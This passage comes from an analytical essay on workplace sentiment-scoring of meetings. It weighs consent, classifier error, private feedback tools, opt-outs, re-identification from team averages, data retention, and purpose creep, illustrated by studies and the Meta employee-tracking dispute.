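The dashboard looks the same whether the team has solved its problems or stopped mentioning them, and a better classifier would not distinguish between the two. This classifier reports 10% plus 0.6 times the true share, so its errors make every change look smaller, whatever caused it. A classifier that made no mistakes would report a fall from 20.0% to 11.1%, which would look like a bigger improvement.

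A manager who reads the flagged remarks would also learn less from them. False alarms make up eight of the 22 flagged remarks before anyone adapts and eight of the 15 after half the criticism disappears, so more than half of what the manager then reads is not negative.

### Why disclosure conflicts with measurement

To consent properly, people need to know what the software counts as negative, but knowing this also helps them avoid a low score. Dr Lind's notice to students states that the software may count a useful warning as negative. This is honest and students ought to know it, but they also learn from it what to leave out. The experiments on monitoring don't show how much this would change what people say in a team meeting.

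Covert recording would keep people from adapting to the score, but only by removing their consent. The scores would still be inaccurate because of the classifier's usual errors. An employer who acted on the results could not keep the recording secret for long, because people would start to wonder how their manager knew. Announcing the recording but hiding the scoring is also deceptive, though less so.

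An organiser who wants both consent and useful data therefore has to give people less reason to adapt, or find ways to notice when they have.

### Partial answers

One option is a habituation period, in which the organiser records several meetings and ignores the early ones while people get used to the microphone. *Meetings and Mood* used each team's first meeting, so it had no such period. There is no established figure for how long a team would need. If the scores have consequences, practice may also make people better at managing what they say. Habituation can also conflict with consent. If people forget about the recording altogether, the organiser should remind them, which undoes some of the benefit.

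Delaying the analysis removes more of the incentive. Dr Lind could leave the transcripts unscored until the course has ended and the teacher has submitted the marks. Students would know that no score could affect how anyone treated them during the project, though they might still worry about who would read the transcript. Nobody could use the scores to help the team while it was working together, so delay suits researchers better than companies that want early warning of strain.

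An anonymous survey can help show when a score has stopped reflecting how a team is doing. If the reported share of negative remarks falls from 22.0% to 16.7% but people's answers about workload and conflict stay the same, they may just be talking differently. The survey could also ask whether people have held anything back in a meeting that month, which a transcript cannot show.

Surveys have their own weaknesses. *WELD* (2025), a dataset paper on emotions in a small workplace team, notes that people misremember how they felt, and that asking them frequently can change how they behave. *Modeling Communication Perception in Development Teams Using Monte Carlo Methods* (Herrmann, Obaidi and Klünder, 2025) also concludes that leaving out one member of a seven-person team can misrepresent its overall mood. In a team of four, everyone would need to answer. The study drew random groups from 45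 developers who had labelled 100 written statements and measured how much their agreement varied, so it tested how people perceived statements, not how they felt. A company that trusts its survey enough to check the sentiment score against it may be able to use the survey alone.

Debriefing means going through the results with the people they describe. Kaur and colleagues did this the day after the recording, and the participants explained the yawns and the angry looks. Chloe could similarly explain that her two negative remarks were warnings about a supplier.

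However, people may be too ready to accept what the software shows them. Kaur's participants judged it accurate at 85% of the 215 points, but it matched their diaries at only 35.4%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because participants were also judging its record of their work activity and had expected little from it. Watching a replay may also lead people to judge themselves as an outsider would. In the study by El-Tawil and colleagues, speakers who rated their feelings after watching themselves on video agreed with observers much more closely (0.78 for positive or negative feeling) than speakers who rated them straight after talking (0.30), although the people who watched themselves had been acting, which may explain some of the difference.

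A debriefing also has to cover what people did not say. Chloe would probably find it easier to tell an outside researcher than Ana that she had kept quiet about a supplier. Researchers sometimes use "debriefing" to mean telling people afterwards about something a study concealed. That kind of debriefing lets people object to any further use of the data, but it comes too late for them to decide what to say in front of the software.

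## Whether limits on use can protect the people recorded

Chloe would have less reason to hold back a warning if nobody who appraises her could see how the software scored it. Supporters of limited use therefore accept team scoring as long as the results help the team and aren't used for appraisal, pay, grades or discipline. They want rules about who sees the data and what happens to it, because they don't think agreement alone protects people. Unlike a ban, these rules would let Dev find out how he comes across.

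Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey and feedback software company Qualtrics, puts forward a version of this view in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). He distinguishes monitoring, which is often secret and leads to punishment, from "listening", which the employer discloses and reports only in aggregate. In his example, a company tells staff at a quarterly webinar that it is analysing their questions in the chat for common themes and for how people feel about them. He also thinks employers should prove that they act on ordinary surveys before they analyse anything else. Qualtrics benefits if employers feel comfortable doing this. The webinar sounds fairly harmless, but a weekly meeting of four people is a harder case.

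### Tools that report back to the team

The best examples of limited use are tools that give feedback to the people in the meeting. Samrose, McDuff and colleagues (2021) built one such tool, a dashboard described in *MeetingCoach*. They first surveyed 120 employees of a large technology company, and nine in ten were interested in feedback after meetings. But participants objected to including sentiment. They doubted its accuracy, found it intrusive, weren't sure how they would use it and pointed out that a negative tone doesn't necessarily make a meeting ineffective.

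The researchers included sentiment anyway but kept each person's score private. Eight teams (49 people) let a bot record 28 of their regular meetings over four weeks. Software measured who spoke and when, transcribed the words and inferred sentiment from faces. The dashboard could also suggest that people with more negative scores voice any concerns they had about the agenda, which would be better advice for Chloe than to sound more cheerful.

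Twenty-three people rated the finished dashboard on seven-point scales. They expected it to make them more aware of their behaviour in meetings (5.45) and to make meetings more inclusive (5.23), but were less sure that it would make meetings more effective (4.45). The sentiment features got lower ratings than the video and the speaking times. Interviewees said that sentiment stayed mostly neutral, so there was little to look at. These are opinions from people who had used the dashboard once, and the study did not measure whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

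*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether private feedback changes behaviour during a meeting. In the study, 68 people in 12 groups had up to 30 minutes to rank items for surviving at sea. Seven groups had a "virtual co-host", a chatbot that tracked speaking time but not sentiment. It privately asked quieter members whether they felt able to contribute. If someone reported a problem, it sent the host a chart of speaking times with suggestions. It could also advise the most talkative member to let others speak.

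Groups with the co-host rated their meetings better for communication and for how little status affected the discussion. Their ratings for discussion quality and teamwork were not clearly different. The co-host's criticism probably didn't cause the improvement. The co-host sent it in only two of the first five groups, and in one of those it did so because a participant had entered the wrong answer. The researchers then triggered it themselves in two more groups. When they left out every group that had received criticism, the results were much the same. They suspect a placebo effect, in which people rate a meeting better because an AI is there to help.

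Recipients mostly ignored the criticism or explained it away. Two of the three talkative members who received messages missed all of them. The third felt they had been fair to everyone, while a teammate in the same meeting was frustrated. One host spoke for 68.7% of the time and finished the task in about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. This host assumed that a quiet member would have spoken up if they had anything to say.

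Limits that prevent a score from harming anyone may also make it less likely to change behaviour. Participants preferred private feedback because it embarrassed nobody, but that also made it easy to ignore. In earlier research, talkative people spoke less when the whole group could see everyone's speaking time. Houtti and colleagues think this was because others could judge them.

A follow-up, *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tried a more forceful method. A chatbot called Emily collected feedback after one meeting and shared it anonymously before the next. It also asked each person to set a goal and recall a time when they had fallen short of it, because the discomfort of noticing the gap can lead people to change.

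In the laboratory, 28 people in seven groups held an ordinary meeting and then a second one after talking to Emily. They rated the second meeting better on four of five measures, but did not report feeling clearly more attached to their group. According to the paper's abstract, speaking times became more balanced, but neither test of this was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.15), so the change could fairly easily be due to chance. Every group had its ordinary meeting first, so practice may explain some of the better ratings, although the researchers used two different tasks and recruited people who already knew one another.

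They then tried Emily with ten people at a consulting firm. None of the measures changed significantly, but a sample this small could reveal only large effects. Only four of the ten gave any feedback, compared with 20 of 28 in the laboratory, and only one of those four offered substantial criticism. Participants were short of time and found the questions unsuitable for quick internal meetings. Most meetings had just two people, so leaving out the sender's name could hardly have hidden who sent the feedback. Some participants did find it useful to stop and reflect before a meeting.

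These studies give some support to limited use, since people liked parts of all three tools and no manager needed to see a score of anyone's mood. But the two studies that looked for changes in behaviour did not use sentiment, and in the one that did, people valued it less than simpler information. If the benefit of scoring a team's tone is this uncertain, the safeguards need to remove most of the risk.

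### Ways to stay out of the recording

Asking for permission before each meeting means that people don't agree in advance to the recording of conversations they can't foresee. It does not remove the pressure to agree, which Samrose and colleagues warn can arise even when a team only wants to improve its own meetings. One participant in the study by Chowdhary and colleagues compared frequent requests to cookie notices on websites, which people accept or reject without thinking. A team that meets every day might do better to request permission to record a month of meetings on one subject, with each person answering privately.

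Refusing is easier if the team can hold an equally useful meeting without a recording. If a recorded meeting produces a searchable transcript and an unrecorded one produces nothing, the person who objects makes everyone's work harder. The organiser can take notes by hand, as Blanche offers to do, and should not pass the job to the person who refused. The software must not discourage people from refusing either. MeetingCoach gave no sentiment score to people who had kept their cameras off, but it suggested that turning on video could help their team engage better. It would have made the same suggestion to someone who had switched the camera off to avoid being scored.

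A pause button lets a team record most of a meeting and leave out a sensitive subject. Meta offered its staff something similar after announcing in April 2026 that it would log their keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption after more than 1,500 people signed a petition. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every exemption request.

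With a 30-minute limit, a single pause would cover only half of an hour-long meeting. Someone also has to anticipate a sensitive subject to pause in time. If Chloe stops the recording just before she mentions the supplier, everyone will guess that she has something awkward to say. A pause would protect people better if it lasted until the team ended it and the software kept no record of who had asked for it. The Meta case shows that employees wanted a way to stop the logging, but not whether a pause button makes people speak more freely in meetings.

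Another option is to score everyone except the person who objects. On a call with separate logins, the software can discard that person's audio before transcribing anything. When people share a microphone, the software has to recognise the person's voice to leave it out, which may require the voiceprint they wanted to avoid. It may still attribute some of their words to a colleague. As with withdrawal, leaving Chloe out would also make the team look more cheerful than it was. Samrose and colleagues recruited only teams in which everyone agreed to take part, so their study doesn't show how well a partial analysis would work.

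### Why a team average can reveal one person

An employer could hide individual scores and show managers only a team average. In a small team, a manager can sometimes reverse the calculation. Suppose five people average 0.20 one week, with each person's score counting equally. The next week one of them, Farah, is on holiday, and the other four average 0.40. If everyone's scores are steady, the five scores add up to 1.00 and the four add up to 1.60, so Farah's score is

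5 × 0.20 - 4 × 0.40 = -0.60.

The manager needs only the dashboard and the holiday calendar to make this estimate. Real scores are less steady, and small changes affect the result. If the other four had averaged 0.35 in the first week, Farah's score would have been -0.40. A short absence therefore gives a rough estimate, and a longer one gives a much better one. The table shows the typical error in the manager's estimate, assuming that each person's weekly score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2.

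| Team size | One week present, one week absent | Ten weeks present, ten weeks absent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 1.77 | 0.56 |

Scores run only from -1 to 1, so a week's holiday reveals almost nothing about someone in a team of 40, but ten weeks of parental leave from a team of five reveals quite a lot. An inaccurate estimate can also hurt Farah if her manager believes it.

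Colleagues can work out an individual's score more easily than the manager can if the software privately shows each person their own score beside the team average. In a team of five, four members who compare scores can calculate the fifth exactly from the average, even when nobody is away. MeetingCoach had a similar weakness because its sentiment graph showed one line for the user and one for the rest of the team. The smallest team in the study had three members, so the second line would have described just two people.

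A common precaution is to hide any average that covers too few people. With a minimum of five, the software would have withheld the 0.40 in Farah's case, and Ana's team of four would never get a score. But the same subtraction can still reveal one person's score in groups just above the limit. If six people average 0.20 and five of them average 0.32 the following week, the absent member's score is 6 × 0.20 - 5 × 0.32 = -0.40. To prevent this, the software would also have to withhold averages for groups that differ by only one or two people. In practice, that means either skipping any week when someone is away or publishing averages less often.

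The software could instead add noise, a small random error, to each average. Suppose the error is typically 0.05. To find Farah's score, the manager multiplies one average by five and the other by four, which also multiplies their errors, so the estimate is typically wrong by about 0.32. An estimate of -0.60 would still suggest that Farah was the negative one. Raising the noise to 0.20 makes the typical error about 1.28, which hides her score well, but a true team average of 0.20 could then easily appear as 0 or 0.40, so the team would learn very little. If the software adds new noise each week, the errors also tend to cancel out when the manager averages the estimates over a long absence.

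Noise is more practical for large groups. One person can move the average of five people by up to 0.40, but the average of 400 people by only 0.005, so a tiny amount of noise is enough to hide any one person's score. Differential privacy, a formal method for adding noise, sets the amount according to this maximum and the number of results the organisation publishes. Granger's webinar is therefore much easier to protect than a team meeting, at least if hundreds of people attend. One of Chowdhary's participants argued that anonymising and aggregating data does not protect people's privacy well enough, and the figures above support this for a team of five.

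A team's average score can cause harm without identifying anyone. If Ana's company judges her by that score, she has a reason to discourage Chloe from giving warnings, even if the score doesn't show who gave them.

### Keeping less data and showing it to fewer people

Software can transcribe and score speech on the user's own computer without sending the conversation to the supplier, which then cannot train AI models on it or lose it in a breach. This would prevent much of what the plaintiffs allege against Otter. However, Blanche notes that most notetakers rely on another company's cloud servers.

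Processing on the device gives less protection against an employer, because the employer usually owns the device. A union organiser in Chowdhary's study said that even if a wellbeing app encrypted everything, the employer might still see who had opened it. Local processing can also make recording easier to hide, since no bot has to join the call. It seems best suited to private feedback. For example, Dev's laptop could score the audio from his own microphone, show him the result and send nothing to anyone else.

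Deleting the audio after scoring prevents anyone from later replaying an argument or running the recording through a voice-analysis tool. But the transcript and scores remain, and Chloe's problem comes entirely from those. Deletion also removes evidence that people may need. MeetingCoach users rated the video highly, and interviewees said the video and transcript helped them check whether the software was right. Lindsay Waninger's discrimination suit also draws on a transcript.

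A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio for two weeks, so that people can dispute a score, and then delete it along with the transcript and the individual labels. The MeetingCoach and Houtti studies did not test whether a promise to delete makes people more candid. Deletion would at least reduce what can leak. With this limit, a team that meets weekly would have about two recordings at any time, instead of about 50 after a year.

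Limits on access matter for the same reason, but they can fail badly. Meta paused its employee tracking programme in June 2026 after letting the whole company see sensitive data, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, also attributes the pause to exposed data. The programme tracked computer use, not conversations, but a badly configured folder of meeting scores could expose people in the same way. One of Chowdhary's participants wanted a weekly digest of everything the system had sent to other people, which would help employees notice unexpected access, though only after it had happened.

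An employer could also hand the data to an independent holder, such as a university or a trustee that staff help to choose. Dr Lind has this role in the student study and keeps the recordings and scores from the teacher. The holder can refuse a manager's request to see one person's results, which an employee in the company's own IT department may find hard to do. But an employer that pays the holder can press for more detailed reports or move the contract elsewhere, and a court can still order the holder to release the data. There is little evidence that this safeguard works. One of Chowdhary's participants said they would trust a company with external oversight more than one accountable only to itself, which is a sensible preference but doesn't show whether such oversight protects staff.

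### Rules for managers

The central promise of the limited-use view is that the results won't be used to evaluate people. People in Schlund and Zitek's experiment reported more autonomy when the stated purpose was developmental, so this promise can change how people feel about being analysed. But it is harder to keep once a manager has seen the results. Ana can leave Chloe's score of -0.67 out of her appraisal and still be influenced by it, perhaps without noticing, when she decides who should lead the next project.

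In the virtual co-host study, participants were comfortable with the host seeing everyone's speaking time, and one host felt it was a tool for looking after people. But the host was a randomly chosen participant with no power over anyone's job. Another participant said that a boss who disliked someone could use the figures against them. A ban on using the scores to evaluate staff is therefore much more convincing if the people who write appraisals cannot open the scores.

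People also need a way to contest a score. If the software misheard Chloe or missed a joke, she could play the audio and have the label corrected. But her warnings were labelled correctly, so she would also need a right to dispute the conclusions drawn about her from the score and to have the score removed. One MeetingCoach user asked for a clearer explanation of what "negative" meant, with examples. People would need that explanation before they could contest anything.

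Contesting a score takes time and draws attention to the remark in question. The people whose speech the software misreads most often would have to contest the most scores, and anyone afraid of their manager may let an error stand. Allowing people to contest scores is therefore useful alongside strict access limits, but a poor replacement for them.

In an impact assessment, the employer works out the risks before the recording starts. EU data protection law requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. One of Chowdhary's participants wanted employers to assess worst-case scenarios and tell workers clearly about the risks. For Ana's team, the company would have to consider who might see Chloe's score, whether a holiday could reveal Farah's, and whether a short survey would serve the same purpose.

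An assessment can prevent simple mistakes, such as leaving a dashboard open to everyone. It does little good if the company has already bought the software and writes the assessment to justify it. Staff should be able to read and challenge it, and the company should repeat it whenever the software or its purpose changes.

### When a company finds a new use for the data

Opponents of limited use can accept that all these rules are sensible and still expect them to weaken over time. A company that scores meetings to help its teams will eventually have a year of results. If it then has to cut jobs, or a new director wants to know who is likely to resign, the data will already be there, and the people who promised to limit its use may have left.

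Granger describes listening as aggregated and free of punishment, but in the same interview he says that employers who want to predict who will perform well or leave should combine surveys, comments and data on behaviour. He adds that they must be open about it and first use the data to improve employees' experience. Even so, a prediction of who will leave is about individuals, and a manager could easily use it when deciding whom to promote.

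Meta's experience shows why employees worry about this. When Meta announced its logging programme, it said the data was "not used for any other purpose" than training AI. In July 2026, 26 employees sued. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report the employees' claim that Meta used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose people for layoffs. All 26 had taken protected leave, and they argue that people on leave could not earn many of the scores. Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. The lawsuit does not prove that Meta broke its promise, and the disputed data may have come from somewhere other than the AI-training programme.

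A judge refused to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). By September, Meta had suspended the programme, a decision that Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) attributes to the protests and the internal leak. Outside pressure and an accidental leak seem to have done more to stop the collection than the original limit on its purpose.

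Some new uses of data are easier to document and defend than others. A rule against every new use would have prevented both the Bar-Ilan study of course records and Waninger's use of the transcript. The danger is greatest when the organisation that holds the data alone decides on the new use and any harm falls on the people recorded.

Supporters of limited use reply that some promises can be checked. An auditor can pick 60 meetings at random from those whose recordings the company should have deleted, and search for the recordings. If the company has kept 5% of all the recordings it should have deleted, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 - 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor can also check access logs to see whether anyone who writes appraisals has opened the scores. A contract can forbid the supplier to train AI on the data and the employer to use it for appraisal, with penalties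 if the audit finds a breach.

Audits and contracts are better at enforcing deletion than at enforcing limits on use. Auditors can search only the systems they know about, and a manager may have exported the figures to a spreadsheet or remembered them. The employer and the supplier can also rewrite their contract, unless employees have a say through a works council or another body with real power. By the time an audit shows that somebody used a score, the person scored may have lost their job, and the audit cannot undo the dismissal.

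The safest way to prevent new uses of old data is not to keep it. If a company wants only a team average, the software can discard the transcript and individual labels as soon as it has calculated the average, though a small team would still have Farah's problem. If the company keeps any scores, the agreement could require it to delete them all before adopting a new purpose, ask everyone for consent again and use only future meetings. Under that rule, a company planning layoffs in July could not use what people had said in April, when they thought they were only helping their team.
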